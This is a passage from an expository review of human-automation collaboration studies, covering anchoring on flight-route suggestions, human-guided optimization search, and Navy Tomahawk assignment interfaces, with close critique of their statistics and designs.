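Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version accepted the eastern route, compared with three with the constraints version and one sketcher. Less exploration cannot explain this difference, though it may explain the result on the Portland flight, because nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, far more than in the other groups.

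The recordings of the pilots thinking aloud suggest a different mechanism. Several pilots saw the eastern suggestion, worked out a western route, and then rejected that route solely because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over its last third. With no other route in mind, they returned to the eastern one without considering what would happen if the storms on either side of it moved. They had come to treat the suggestion as the default, and they examined it less critically than the alternative. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

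Layton and colleagues therefore object to "overreliance" as an explanation because it implies that people accepted the suggestion blindly. The sketchers, who did the work themselves, also sometimes chose poorly. One chose the eastern route with no suggestion from the program. At each fix, he compared only the next possible legs and picked the one that looked safest, without ever considering whether to go west overall. Another drew a path east around the entire storm that used 24% more fuel than the western route.

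The Albuquerque flight had no single right answer. A storm near Dallas was drifting slowly northeast. The northern route saved 3 minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the southern route was more certain to avoid the storm. Ten of the thirty pilots chose south. Pilots with the automatic version chose the suggested northern route somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Layton and colleagues conclude from this flight that experienced pilots differ in how they value safety margins and fuel, so they need tools to build their own routes even when the program has a good one.

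### How far ten pilots per version can take the argument

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an earlier report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor change of route. That was four pilots compared with one, in groups of ten. If the design had no effect, a gap at least that wide would still appear about 30% of the time. The evidence that the design changed what pilots explored, and which route they took on the Portland flight, is much stronger than the evidence that it led them to accept a poor change of route.

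The order of the flights may also have mattered. The program had worked well for the pilots twice before the Cheyenne flight, which could have made them more willing to trust it. The experiment also cannot show how often a planning program would fail in service, because the researchers chose weather that would make it fail. An airline deciding between these designs would need the failure rate to weigh the fuel saved on flights like the one from Oakland against the danger on flights like the one from Cheyenne.

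The team repeated the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan and follow flights, and described it in a NASA report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, then drew on results from 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots. They concluded that a recommendation shown early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can significantly affect how the person assesses the situation and judges the alternatives. The dispatchers' results make it less likely that the effect is peculiar to pilots. But the same researchers ran the same scenarios, so the repetition provides little evidence about other kinds of weather or other programs.

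The experiment compares an early suggestion with one on request and with none. No version of the program waited until the pilot had finished a draft before showing its suggestion, so the experiment leaves open whether a late suggestion would have been better.

### Putting the person's answer first

Researchers have directly tested whether people should see the machine's recommendation before or after making their own decision, but in tasks where they judge a case instead of building a plan. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarizes the results. People who see the recommendation first are more prone to anchoring, or giving too much weight to what they saw first. Making a provisional decision beforehand has helped people avoid following wrong recommendations. However, one experiment found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders, even though people who answered first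 were 65% more likely to revise their answers.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) suggests a possible reason. It reanalyses an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting risk, in which some participants saw the question together with the AI's recommendation and others made a prediction first and then revised it. The reanalysis suggests that predicting first can improve how people rely on the AI, but doesn't necessarily help them tell when its recommendation is likely to be better than their own. The pilots needed this ability, because the right response was to accept the program's advice on the Oakland flight and reject it on the Cheyenne flight.

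Reading order also affects opinions when there is no correct answer. *First Impressions* (September 2026) tested shoppers' reactions to AI summaries and user reviews. It reports that participants' attitudes and intentions to buy moved further in the direction of what they read when the AI summary came first, while user reviews had the same influence in either position. This is good evidence that machine-written text has more influence when people read it first, but shoppers choose a product rather than construct a plan.

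*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) uses a mathematical model to show why that weight can be harmful even when the program is usually right. In the model, an algorithm ranks a set of options and passes its top few to a person, who picks one. If the person treats the algorithm's ranking as correct but makes some errors in following it, the pair always does worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate either is.

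Suppose the program's first choice is the best route 70% of the time and its second choice is best 20% of the time. A person with no information beyond the ranking who takes the second choice on one flight in five will get the best route on 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% of flights. Departing from the ranking helps only if the person has information the program lacks, such as how Texas thunderstorms behave. Total anchoring is an extreme assumption that does not describe the pilots, since six of the ten with the automatic version turned down the eastern route. In the model, weaker anchoring also makes it harder, but not impossible, for the person and program together to beat the algorithm.

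Asking people to go first also makes more work for them. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, points out that a two-step process, like an interruption, requires extra mental effort to take in new information and reconsider an earlier judgment. A flight crew with a storm ahead may not have time to do this.

People also choose their own order of work, so a designer who sets when a proposal appears cannot ensure that they have thought about the problem by then. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), twelve people thought aloud while using a writing assistant that produced a plan and then a draft. Four read the plan first, five concentrated on the draft, and three consulted the plan only occasionally. Five read the task material before using the AI, and seven read it only afterwards.

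Another approach is to drop the recommendation. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares a system that recommends a decision to pilots in an emergency with one that only helps them evaluate their surroundings throughout the flight. The rationale is that a recommendation pushes pilots to work backward from an answer, while continuous support lets them work forward from the situation, as the sketchers did when they zoomed in on the next leg.

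### Programs that criticise a person's draft

In a critiquing system, the person drafts a plan first and the program then comments on it, as the validation function did for the students planning their degrees. The sketching version came close, calculating the fuel and time for each route a pilot drew, but it left the pilot to notice any problem. Layton and colleagues proposed adding an alert for routes that pass too close to a developing storm. A similar alert about headwinds might have helped the sketchers who went south on the Oakland flight without opening the wind display.

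However, a critic can be as brittle as a planner. If the program had commented on pilots' drafts for the Cheyenne flight using the same forecast, it would not have flagged the eastern route, which met its strictest limits on turbulence and precipitation. The pilot would at least have examined the storms before receiving this false reassurance. A critic that only finds faults also cannot suggest a route the pilot never considered. A person who knows what the program checks may draft with those checks in mind, so the program can influence a plan before it comments.

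The experiment with students' degree plans directly compared criticism with suggestions, but its measures cannot show whether students who received only criticism put more of their own ideas into the plan.

Layton and colleagues also suggested having the program work out the best route in each direction, such as one north of the storm and one south. The pilot would choose among these routes without proposing any. Layton and colleagues expected that comparing the routes would draw attention to the storms themselves, but they warned that pilots might fixate on the routes displayed and miss a better one.

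Commercial software has since offered dispatchers unrequested suggestions while they are planning a route. Aerospace America describes Flyways, a program that Alaska Airlines tried for six months from mid-2020. It alerts dispatchers to possible improvements, such as a small change of path that would catch a better wind and save seven minutes. Dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions. This is far below the nine in ten pilots who took the suggested route on the Portland flight, but those pilots needed a new route, while the dispatchers were already working on their own. The acceptance rate also does not show whether dispatchers rejected the other suggestions because they were poor, arrived too late, or saved too little time to be worth reworking the plan.

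## Experiments in which people guide an optimization algorithm

The airline pilots who set limits on turbulence and then asked for the shortest route were guiding a search, but the experiment compared three designs and did not measure how much the guidance improved a route. Around 2000, researchers at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories in Massachusetts set out to measure this. They let people direct an optimization program while it ran, and compared the scores with those the same program reached alone, often after running for much longer.

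These experiments use interactive optimization, which Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens call mixed-initiative optimization. They define it as a user and a system working together on combinatorial problems such as planning and scheduling, where the number of possible answers grows very rapidly with the size of the problem. Designers have divided the work in several ways. In interactive evolution, the program generates solutions, the person picks some of them, and the program breeds the next batch from those. Other systems let the person adjust settings or add constraints during the search. A scheduler for space shuttle operations let people change the schedule by hand and then ask the program to repair any conflicts their changes had caused.

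*Human-guided search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2009), a survey of the Mitsubishi project, argues that people understand a plan better and trust it more if they helped make it, and that they often know things they cannot enter into the program. It also argues that people are better than programs at some parts of the search itself, such as seeing patterns on a map. The project's experiments tested only this last claim, because they scored every solution by the program's own formula. Such a test gives no credit for knowing about an unrecorded deadline, as the baker did with the hospital's bread.

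### One working solution and three kinds of mark

Human-Guided Search, or HuGS, displays a single working solution, such as a delivery route on a map. Each problem consists of elements, such as customers, and the developer defines the moves that can change a solution, such as adding a customer to the route. The person can make these moves by hand or start a search for improvements, which they can watch and stop at any time. They can also return to an earlier solution, because the program saves past solutions along with any it computed before the session.

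The person guides the search by marking each element with a high, medium or low "mobility", which the screen shows as a colour. Every move the program makes must operate on a high-mobility element and must not alter a low-mobility one. The program can shift a medium-mobility element only to make way for a high-mobility one.

Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2002), in *Human-Guided Tabu Search*, illustrate the rule with seven elements in a row, where the only possible move swaps two neighbours. Without marks, the program can reach all 7! = 5,040 orderings. Suppose the elements start in numerical order, and the person marks element 3 low, elements 5 and 6 medium, and the others high. Element 3 can't move, and nothing can cross it, so the row splits into two separate problems:

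- Elements 1 and 2, on the left, have 2! = 2 orderings.
- Elements 4, 5, 6 and 7, on the right, would have 4! = 24 orderings, but 5 and 6 cannot swap with each other. Only the half that keep 5 ahead of 6 remain, which is 12.

The program can therefore reach 2 × 12 = 24 orderings, or 1/210 of the original number. Klau and colleagues give 12 in both papers, but that counts only the right side. No other starting order gives 12 under their rule. The error does not affect their point that a few marks can greatly shrink a search.

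### A search that cannot immediately undo its last step

The bakery's program in the earlier example stopped at the first route that no single swap could improve. Tabu search can continue past such a route. At each step it makes the best available move, even if the solution gets worse, and temporarily forbids moves that would return it to the solution it just left.

The Mitsubishi version does this with the same marks that people use. When the program swaps two elements, it sets both to medium for a fixed number of steps. Two medium elements cannot swap, so the program cannot immediately reverse the move.

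A second control keeps the program from working on the same few elements. The program ranks the elements by how often it has altered them, and an element's diversity is its rank divided by the number of elements. With 100 customers, the one it has moved most often scores 0.01 and the one it has moved least often scores 1. If the average diversity of recent moves falls below a minimum set by the user, the program sets the low-scoring elements to medium for one step, which forces it to work on elements it has altered less often.

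This control had a large effect. In one test problem, Crossing, rows of points are joined by lines, and the aim is to reorder the points in each row so that as few lines as possible cross. After five minutes without human help, the program averaged 85.0 crossings with the minimum set to 0, 37.9 with it set to 0.8, and 43.4 with it set to 0.9.

Klau and colleagues chose this design partly because people could follow it. In an earlier version, users had trouble understanding a weight they had to set, which traded variety against the quality of each move. Users in training easily understood the minimum. They could also step through a search and watch the program change the colours, which they already knew from using the marks themselves.

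### Ten minutes with a person against hours without one

The first experiment with guided tabu search used Crossing and a problem called Delivery. In Delivery, a truck with a limited driving distance must deliver as many packages as possible to 300 scattered customers. Four students worked on each problem, one of them on both, after two to four hours of training. Each student did five 10-minute trials with tabu search and five with a simpler "greedy" search, which tries single moves, then pairs, then triples, and makes the first improvement it finds. The researchers then ran tabu search alone on the same problems for two and a half hours.

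On average, unguided tabu search took 61 minutes on Delivery and 79 minutes on Crossing to match or beat the results of 10 minutes of guided tabu search. The trial-by-trial results are less favourable to the students.

| Time unguided search had | Delivery: guided result better, worse | Crossing: guided result better, worse, tied |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16, 4 | 14, 3, 3 |
| 20 minutes | 10, 10 | 11, 6, 3 |
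| 60 minutes | 8, 12 | 10, 8, 2 |
| 150 minutes | 4, 16 | 9, 9, 2 |

With equal time, the students clearly improved the results. But on Delivery, the unguided program had overtaken them within 20 minutes in half the trials. The average time to overtake them was 61 minutes, raised by four trials in which the program never caught up. If the researchers counted each of those trials as 150 minutes, the four account for 30 of the 61 minutes. On Crossing, the students still won as many trials as they lost after two and a half hours, but they won by an average of 2.33 crossings and lost by an average of 6.89. Across all twenty trials, the unguided program was ahead by an average of about two crossings.

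The twenty guided trials on each problem covered only ten different layouts or maps, each attempted by two people. Klau and colleagues note that some students consistently did better than others. They recruited from selective universities because they wanted to show that some people can guide a search, not that most can.

In a further experiment, people started from a result that was harder to improve, which the program had produced by running alone for five hours. Experienced users, including some of the researchers, then had half an hour to improve it, while the program continued alone for up to ten more hours. Lower scores are better. In Job shop, which schedules operations on machines, the score is the time at which the last job finishes.

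| Problem | Instances | After 5 hours alone | Plus half an hour guided | Plus 10 hours alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 4 | 61.46 | 60.86 | 60.94 |
| Crossing | 8 | 253.13 | 251.13 | 250.75 |
| Job shop | 6 | 958 | 952.33 | 954 |

Klau and colleagues conclude that the users improved the solutions slightly more in half an hour than the program did in ten. The averages support this on Delivery and Job shop. On Crossing, the program alone did better on average because it found a much better solution than the user did in one case. The average differences are all under half a percent. The users had built the system or knew it well, so these results are closer to the best that guidance could achieve than to what a typical planner would add.

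The comparison also depends on how good the unguided program was. On the smaller Crossing problems, a set of standard graph-drawing programs averaged 36.63 crossings, slightly fewer than the 37.9 from five minutes of unguided tabu search. The best possible average was 33.13. The students' guided results therefore show what people added to a general-purpose program, not to the best specialized one.

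### Trucks, rectangles and proteins

The project began with vehicle routing. *Human-Guided Simple Search* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2000) tested human guidance on problems in which trucks must reach 100 customers within set hours and without exceeding their capacity. The search was exhaustive, so it lacked tabu search's ways of escaping dead ends. The computer first spent 90 minutes producing some promising starting solutions, and people then guided the search for another 90 minutes.

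The guided solutions needed 11.88 trucks on average, while the same program running alone for 20 hours needed 12.06, a difference of about one truck on every five or six problems. The best known solutions averaged 11.5 trucks, so guidance closed roughly a third of the gap. The guided result matched the best by any single algorithm published up to 1999, and the unguided one was not competitive. In one respect, this is stronger evidence than the student trials that people helped, because the program alone had far more time. But Anderson and colleagues' search was weaker than the tabu search that came later.

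In the packing problem, the program must fit rectangles without overlap into a strip of fixed width and make the strip as short as possible. The standard method places the rectangles one at a time, each as low and then as far left as it will go. The project's improved version tried many orders that tended to put large rectangles first. On average, it came within 5.3% of the optimum after one minute and was still about 4% away after two hours.

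Users then tried to get 1% closer to the optimum than the two-hour result. They reached this target within half an hour on all 15 problems, taking 14 to 17 minutes on average for problems of 49 to 97 rectangles. Klau and colleagues note that this is not a direct comparison, since the users knew the target score and could stop once they reached it. Still, on another published problem without a known optimum, users found a packing of height 46 in about 15 minutes, while the best published height had been 47.

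Users helped by recognising a tightly packed area, freezing it, and letting the program rearrange the rest. They also made repairs of several steps, which often produced packings that the standard method could not reach with any order of rectangles. In these repairs, users created a small part of the solution themselves.

People had much less success guiding a program on a simplified protein-folding problem. The program lays a chain of amino acids on a grid without overlaps, and scores a point for each pair of water-repelling acids that are adjacent on the grid but not in the chain. Users found this hard to guide, perhaps because the geometry is unintuitive. One of the researchers did improve a five-hour solution in under an hour, but Klau and colleagues offer this only as an anecdote.

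People also contributed to the protein program through a move designed for its users. Moving a chain by hand was tedious, so the developers made a tool that lets the user move one amino acid and pulls as few others as possible after it. They then used the same move in a tabu search, which ran without human help and produced new best solutions to the three longest test problems they could find. On one of these, a chain of 85 amino acids, the search scored 53 points, though other researchers had thought 52 was the maximum.

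### Which parts of the work people did well

In *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization*, Scott, Lesh and Klau (2001) separately tested each job that a person does in such a system. Three people, each with at least eight hours of experience, worked on truck schedules for 100 customers.

| Task | Users' results | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mark customers to focus a two-minute search | Improved 63% of schedules | Search without marks: 50% |
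| Pick the customers whose reassignment would improve the schedule | 16%, 19% and 9% of picks correct | Random picks: 11% |
| Decide when to stop a search | 74% to 81% of the possible gain, in just under 60 seconds on average | Always stopping at 60 seconds: 68%; at 90 seconds: 80% |

People were best at deciding when to stop the algorithm. The program reported its progress as it ran, and users judged from this whether more time was likely to be worthwhile. They achieved about the same results in under a minute as a fixed stopping rule did in a minute and a half.

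Focusing gave mixed results. For the first 30 to 40 seconds, all three users' marks gave much better results than a search without marks. After the full two minutes, only one user's marks still gave better results. This is probably because marks get the program to complex moves in a small area sooner, but also rule out improvements elsewhere that a wider search eventually finds. Scott and colleagues suggest that a program could relax the user's marks as time passes, or encourage shorter searches.

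Users did worst at picking individual customers, and they hated it. One called it "brutal", and another said that finding the best customer to move is "what the computer is good at". Only the user who scored 19% was clearly better than chance. Random picking would match the user who scored 16% about one time in six, and the third user did slightly worse than random. The task was hard partly because a target often had to move together with one or two other customers, and the feedback did not show which ones.

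The three users also had different ideas about where to look. On average they gave the same mark to only 23% of customers, not far above the roughly 15% expected if they had marked at random in the same proportions. They agreed on 86% of customers on one schedule and on none on another. One user looked for half-empty trucks near full ones. Others looked for overlapping routes whose customers had flexible delivery times.

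Two beginners later did about 40 focusing trials each, and searches focused by their marks improved 68% of schedules, compared with 56% for unfocused search. Yet on 58% of the schedules, the two beginners' scores differed by at least half of the largest improvement that any search had found. One beginner did worse towards the end of each day and blamed tiredness. Scott and colleagues suggest that groups might do better than individuals, or that one person should run several searches on each schedule.

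The two studies had only five participants in total, so these percentages are imprecise. The ranking of the tasks by difficulty is more convincing, because the gaps are wide and the users' comments agree with it.

### Guidance, edits and a few ideas of their own

In Cummings and Bruni's terms, the person using HuGS is both the moderator, who starts and stops every search, and the decider, who chooses which solution to keep. The program is the main generator. People contribute mostly guidance, by marking what may change, and edits, by moving elements by hand. Returning to an earlier solution is a choice among options. Nobody in these experiments had to write a complete solution, although the packing repairs show that some people created parts of one.

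Guidance and edits worked best together. Users typically tried to escape a dead end by making several moves by hand, even though the score got worse, and then restarting the search. They sometimes set elements to low so that the program could not simply return to where it had been. Klau and colleagues report that most of these attempts failed, but that a series of them often produced a new best solution. Efficient users planned their next attempt while the computer was running the current one. In short trials, it was better to leave the program alone for the first minute or two, when it made its fastest progress.

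An invented Delivery map shows why the person was useful. Five customers live in a village 30 units from the rest of the route, and each wants five packages. Dropping one of them loses five packages and saves only about one unit of driving, so the program doesn't do it. Dropping all five loses 25 packages but saves more than 60 units, which may be enough to deliver far more than 25 packages elsewhere. The program considers one change at a time, so it would have to make four bad moves before the good one. A person looking at the map can see the detour, remove the whole village and set its customers to low. The program then uses the freed distance for other deliveries.

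A count of who proposed each step would miss this contribution, as it would miss the baker's 7:20 deadline. The Mitsubishi researchers could detect it because they also ran the program without the person. The software also logged users' actions, but Klau and colleagues report scores, not how many moves people made by hand.

The users could not change the formula itself, although operators could in some experiments on replanning missions for unmanned vehicles. HuGS offers another way to handle conflicting goals. One application schedules cars through a factory's paint shop, where grouping cars by colour saves solvent but can bunch together the cars that are hard to assemble. The developers let the user balance these goals by guiding the search, without having to express the balance as a number.

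### Giving false answers to steer a program

People will also guide a program that gives them no controls for doing so. *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (Colella, Daee and colleagues, 2020) studied Bayesian optimization, a method for problems where each test takes a lot of time or money. The program uses the few points it has tested to estimate the whole curve and how uncertain that estimate is at each place. It then tests the point where the estimate plus the uncertainty is highest.

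Twenty-one participants could see a curve that was hidden from the program. To search for the curve's peak, the program prompted them for its height at a series of points, and they could answer as they liked. Truthful answers could lead the program to settle on a minor peak, while an exaggerated answer could send it to an unexplored stretch that contained the highest one. The score was the greatest true height among the points tested so far.

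Participants' answers were wrong by 20 on average, on a scale where 100 was the largest error the screen allowed. The program found higher points with their answers than with truthful ones, and found them faster. Only two participants did worse than the truthful baseline. One had not understood the task, and the other had sometimes answered at random to see what would happen. The best results seemed to come from moderate exaggeration.

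The participants could see the right answer, which planners rarely can. The experiment shows that people can pass on what they know through an input designed for something else, not that they know more than an optimizer. Similarly, if the bakery's program has no field for deadlines, the baker might enter a false closing time to get the bread to the hospital by 7:20. A log would then show an incorrect entry, even though the baker had supplied the most important constraint.

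Participants could see the program's current estimate and its uncertainty. In a small pilot without these on display, people steered much worse. Klau and colleagues had shown the tabu search's marks on the screen for a similar reason.

### Whether a stronger program needs less guidance

Klau and colleagues ran their 2002 trials in unoptimized Java on a 1,000 MHz computer, and their survey lists as an open question whether human guidance matters more or less as programs get faster. Their data suggest it matters less. With greedy search, the weaker program, 10 minutes of guidance was worth more than 150 minutes of unguided running on Delivery and 135 on Crossing. With tabu search, the better program, it was worth 61 minutes on Delivery and 79 on Crossing.

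Some of what people contribute can also become part of the program, as the protein move did. The developers of a packing program improved it by watching it run and noticing where it did unnecessary work. The improved program solved problems with 25 rectangles exactly in an average of 96 seconds, when the best published results had been more than 5% above the optimum. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that computers might one day automate whatever strategies their users followed.

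Large problems are another difficulty because a person cannot see the whole solution at once and spot something like a distant village. Most of the project's problems had at most a few hundred elements, few enough to fit on a screen.

A faster search doesn't help, however, if the formula is wrong or incomplete. *SailSearch* (2026) describes AI agents that could write and test their own methods for combinatorial problems under a person's direction. Most of the person's corrections concerned objectives, the evidence needed for a claim, and the use of computing time, and the person made fewer technical suggestions.

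When the agents were looking for ways to generate hard test problems, the person required the problems to be hard for both local search and CPLEX, a widely used commercial solver. This ruled out one variant after CPLEX solved an example within seconds. In another part of the project, the person asked whether a slow calculation was worth the time it took, and the agent compared the alternatives and developed a schedule that tries fast searches first. These requests are guidance about what counts as a good answer, whereas the marks in HuGS concern where to look for one.

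The person's questions also worked much like a return to an earlier solution. The agent had moved on from one of its generators but kept the code and measurements. When the person asked which generator had the strongest evidence, the agent could compare this one with its later attempts, and it went back to it to produce the final set of test problems. The number of messages is not a measure of how much they improved the result. Measuring that would require a comparison like the one the Mitsubishi researchers made, with the same agents also working on the same problems alone.

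## Tomahawk strike-planning experiments with three interfaces

In the mid-2000s, Cummings, Bruni and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared three interfaces they had built for assigning Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions. Each successive interface gave the program a larger share of the planning, but in all three a person ran the process and approved the final plan.

### Pairing missions with missiles

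A Tomahawk is a missile that ships and submarines fire at targets on land. A strike planner matches missions that others have already worked out with the missiles on the available vessels.

Some conditions are hard constraints, which no acceptable plan may break. The version of the task that Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues used in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* had two:

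- Navigation: a mission may need a missile that steers by satellite (GPS), one that follows a stored image of the target area (DSMAC), or one that has both.
- Warhead: a mission may need a penetrating warhead, a unitary one (a single charge) or submunitions (many small charges).

Other constraints are soft, meaning they are preferences. The planner should cover the most important missions first, use missiles with a high "firing rate" (probability of hitting the target), and use missiles from ships due back in port soon, presumably because those ships take their unused missiles with them. *Optimizing Assignment of Tomahawk Cruise Missiles* (Newman et al., 2011) illustrates how an assignment also affects what the fleet can do in later strikes.

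An invented example shows how these conditions interact. There are three missions but only two missiles, X and Y, both with the right warhead. X has GPS and hits its target 80% of the time, while Y has both GPS and DSMAC and hits 90% of the time. The radar site (high priority) and the bridge (low priority) require GPS, and the depot (medium priority) requires DSMAC. Boussemart and colleagues scored a plan's mission coverage by weighting high-, medium- and low-priority missions at 60, 30 and 10. The example uses those weights but omits the parts of their score for firing rate and days to port.

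Suppose a heuristic starts with the most important mission, assigns it the missile most likely to hit, and then moves on to the next. It assigns Y to the radar site. The depot requires DSMAC, which X lacks, so the heuristic skips the depot and assigns X to the bridge.

| Plan | Radar site | Depot | Bridge | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heuristic's | Y | No missile | X | 60 + 10 = 70 |
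| After a person reassigns both missiles | X | Y | No missile | 60 + 30 = 90 |

The person notices that only Y can serve the depot. Moving Y there somewhat reduces accuracy at the radar site, but the plan now covers a medium-priority mission instead of a low-priority one.

The MIT interfaces also used a heuristic, though not necessarily this one. In the version that Boussemart and colleagues tested, the heuristic's plans always met the hard constraints, but it considered only a few other criteria and usually did not find the best plan. People could therefore improve on its plans, as TRAINS-95 users could improve on the routes from its weak planner. Newman and colleagues treated Tomahawk assignment as an optimization problem, and a person would have less to correct in an optimizer's plan, at least on the criteria in its formula.

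### Three ways to build the same plan

The codes in the table give the levels of the moderator, generator and decider roles, in that order, from 2 (the person) to −2 (the program).

| Interface | Display | How a plan is made | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tables of raw data | The person matches missiles to missions by hand | (2, 1, 2) |
| 2 | The same tables, plus a search called Automatch | The person matches by hand, uses Automatch, or combines the two | (2, 0, 2) |
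| 3 | Graphics only | Automatch does most of the work, using the few criteria that the person can select | (2, −1, 2) |

The software in interface 1 only sorts the data, summarises the assignments by category, and warns when a missile does not fit a mission. The person makes every match.

In interface 2, a planner using Automatch first selects and ranks criteria, such as mission priority. The program then searches for a set of matches according to that ranking. The planner can keep the result, change it by hand, or change the criteria and search again. This one interface therefore allows guidance, edits, origination and ratification.

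Interface 3 has a similar button, but fewer criteria. The planner no longer sees the raw tables and has tools only for sensitivity analysis, which examines how the program's solution would change if the inputs did. Planners can still guide the search, but in fewer ways and with less data for judging what the program missed.

### The test with Navy personnel

Cummings and Bruni tested the interfaces with 20 US Navy personnel, the kind of people who would use such a tool. Their handbook chapter, *Collaborative Human–Automation Decision Making*, reports that performance was best with interfaces 1 and 2, which did not differ significantly (p = 0.119). Performance with interface 3 was significantly worse than with interface 1 (p = 0.011) and interface 2 (p = 0.031). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the interfaces were equally good.

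The first comparison does not establish that the interfaces with and without Automatch were equally good, because a test with 20 people can easily miss a moderate difference. The other two comparisons are stronger evidence, but not equally strong. Making three comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm, and a common correction is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by three, which gives about 0.017. If the published p-values don't already include a correction, the difference between interfaces 1 and 3 passes this stricter test, but the difference between interfaces 2 and 3 does not. The chapter ranks the interfaces without giving the size of the differences, so readers cannot judge how much worse the plans from interface 3 were.

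Cummings and Bruni attribute the loss to the generator role, or who generated the plan, because the moderator and decider codes were the same for all three interfaces. They conclude that operators did as well when they shared the work equally with the program as when they led it, but struggled when the program led.

However, interface 3 also replaced the tables with graphics, removed the raw data and cut the number of criteria, and any of these could have hurt performance. Cummings and Bruni acknowledge that trust and the design of the visualization probably affected the results. They could have separated the causes by also testing a graphical interface with the full set of criteria and a table interface with the reduced set. If people did badly with both graphical interfaces, the likely cause would be the display, and if they did badly with both reduced sets, it would be how little they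 could tell the program.

Cummings and Bruni suggest that the way to improve interface 3 may be to raise the moderator's level instead of changing the generator's. But they had already coded its moderator as 2, the highest level on their scale, which means the operator had complete control of the process, so the level could not be raised.

### Why the same researchers found no clear winner

A year after the chapter, Cummings and Bruni (2010), in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems*, reached a more cautious conclusion about three such designs for mission planning. None of the three ways of dividing the work was clearly best across several measures. They wrote that the choice should depend on weighing advantages and drawbacks, including the operator's workload, whether the design conforms to its intended characteristics, and how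 well the mission goes.

The two conclusions are compatible because they use different measures. The chapter ranks the interfaces on overall performance alone. One design dominates another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so an interface that produces the worst plans is not dominated if it is best on another measure, such as workload. A planner with an hour might prefer the tables, but with only two minutes might accept a somewhat worse plan that takes much less effort.

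The chapter's result is therefore a reason to be wary of interface 3 when plan quality matters most, but it is not evidence that a program should never lead in generating plans. Neither ranking measures how much of the finished plans came from the operators, though the laboratory had developed a tool that could show part of this.

### Reconstructing a planner's steps from mouse clicks

After a planning session, a tool called TRACS (Tracking Resource Allocation Cognitive Strategies) produces a picture of the steps the person took. In *Visualizing operators' cognitive strategies in multivariate optimization*, Bruni, Marquez and colleagues (2006) applied it to strike planning and to planning routes for astronauts walking on the moon. In both, they identified clear patterns of behaviour that could be correlated with how well people did.

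The software works from a log in which the interface records each click, hover, and other use of the screen. Boussemart and colleagues' version, TRACS2.5D, passes each set of three successive mouse actions to a parser, a program that sorts the actions by type. The parser determines what the person was doing, such as browsing or selecting, and how detailed the information was. The researchers then looked through the results for recurring sequences and used another program to count them.

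They found three sequences, which together covered about 85% of all interactions:

| Sequence | What it suggests about the person's part |
|---|---|
| Browse, evaluate, select | The person is examining the data and choosing something from it |
| Browse, select, create a match | The person is pairing a missile with a mission by hand |
| Select criterion, call Automatch, evaluate match | The person is guiding the program and then checking its result |

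This comes closer than a score does to recording contributions, because the second sequence marks a match that a person made and the third marks a request for the program's version. But the second sequence looks the same whether a planner is building a plan from nothing or correcting one of Automatch's matches. To tell these apart, a researcher would also have to check whether the program had already filled that mission, which a log of the matches on the screen would show.

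Mouse actions are a less certain guide to what planners were thinking. A planner who hovers over a missile may be considering it or may have paused to think about something else. Another might compare several missiles by eye without touching the mouse, which TRACS would not record. The correlation between a pattern and performance also does not show that the pattern produces better plans, since capable planners may simply work differently.

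### New orders with 90 seconds left

Boussemart and colleagues used TRACS in an experiment on how people respond to time pressure. Earlier research had found that people under time pressure work faster, focus mainly on the information they consider important, or ignore some information. They also tend to stick with one method even when it is a poor one. Boussemart and colleagues expected that people would also rely more on the automation.

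Their interface, StrikeView, let participants make matches by hand or with Automatch, as interface 2 did. They recruited 18 people, mostly MIT students, and lost the data from two to software faults. The remaining 16 could practise for as long as they liked. Each then did two five-minute scenarios with more missions than missiles. One scenario ran without interruption. In the other, a message from "Central Command" reversed the mission priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving participants 90 seconds to revise their plans. Nine participants did the uninterrupted scenario first.

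In the invented case, the reversal lowers the improved plan's score from 90 to 40. The plan covered the radar site and the depot, and under the new orders the radar site is worth 10, so the total is 10 + 30. The bridge is now worth 60, so moving X from the radar site to the bridge brings the score back to 90. A person can see this at once with two missiles, but a planner who has matched a full list by hand for more than three minutes may have to redo much of the work.

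Boussemart and colleagues grouped the sessions by whether the participant called Automatch never, once, or at least twice. The odds of being in a higher group were twice as high with the change of orders as without it (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). For example, if 40% of participants used Automatch in the calm scenario, doubling the odds from 40 to 60 to 80 to 60 would mean that about 57% used it with the change. The ends of the interval correspond to about 44% and 70%, so the true effect could be slight or large.

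To check whether the scenarios themselves were responsible, the researchers compared the number of calls during the first three and a half minutes, before the orders changed, and found no significant difference. The change of orders therefore probably caused the extra calls, but this does not show that people came to depend more on the program. A participant who used Automatch once in the calm scenario might need it twice in the other, once for each set of orders, and would move up a group without relying on it more for each plan. A third scenario, with the same reversal but plenty of time to respond, would have separated the effect of a deadline from the effect of planning twice.

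A call is also only a request for a plan. The count doesn't measure ratification because it doesn't record whether the participant kept, edited or discarded the plan.

Overall performance did not differ significantly between the scenarios. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the time pressure may have been too mild to matter, or that the extra use of automation made up for it. The data fit both explanations, but with 16 participants, the test could also have missed a modest loss in performance.

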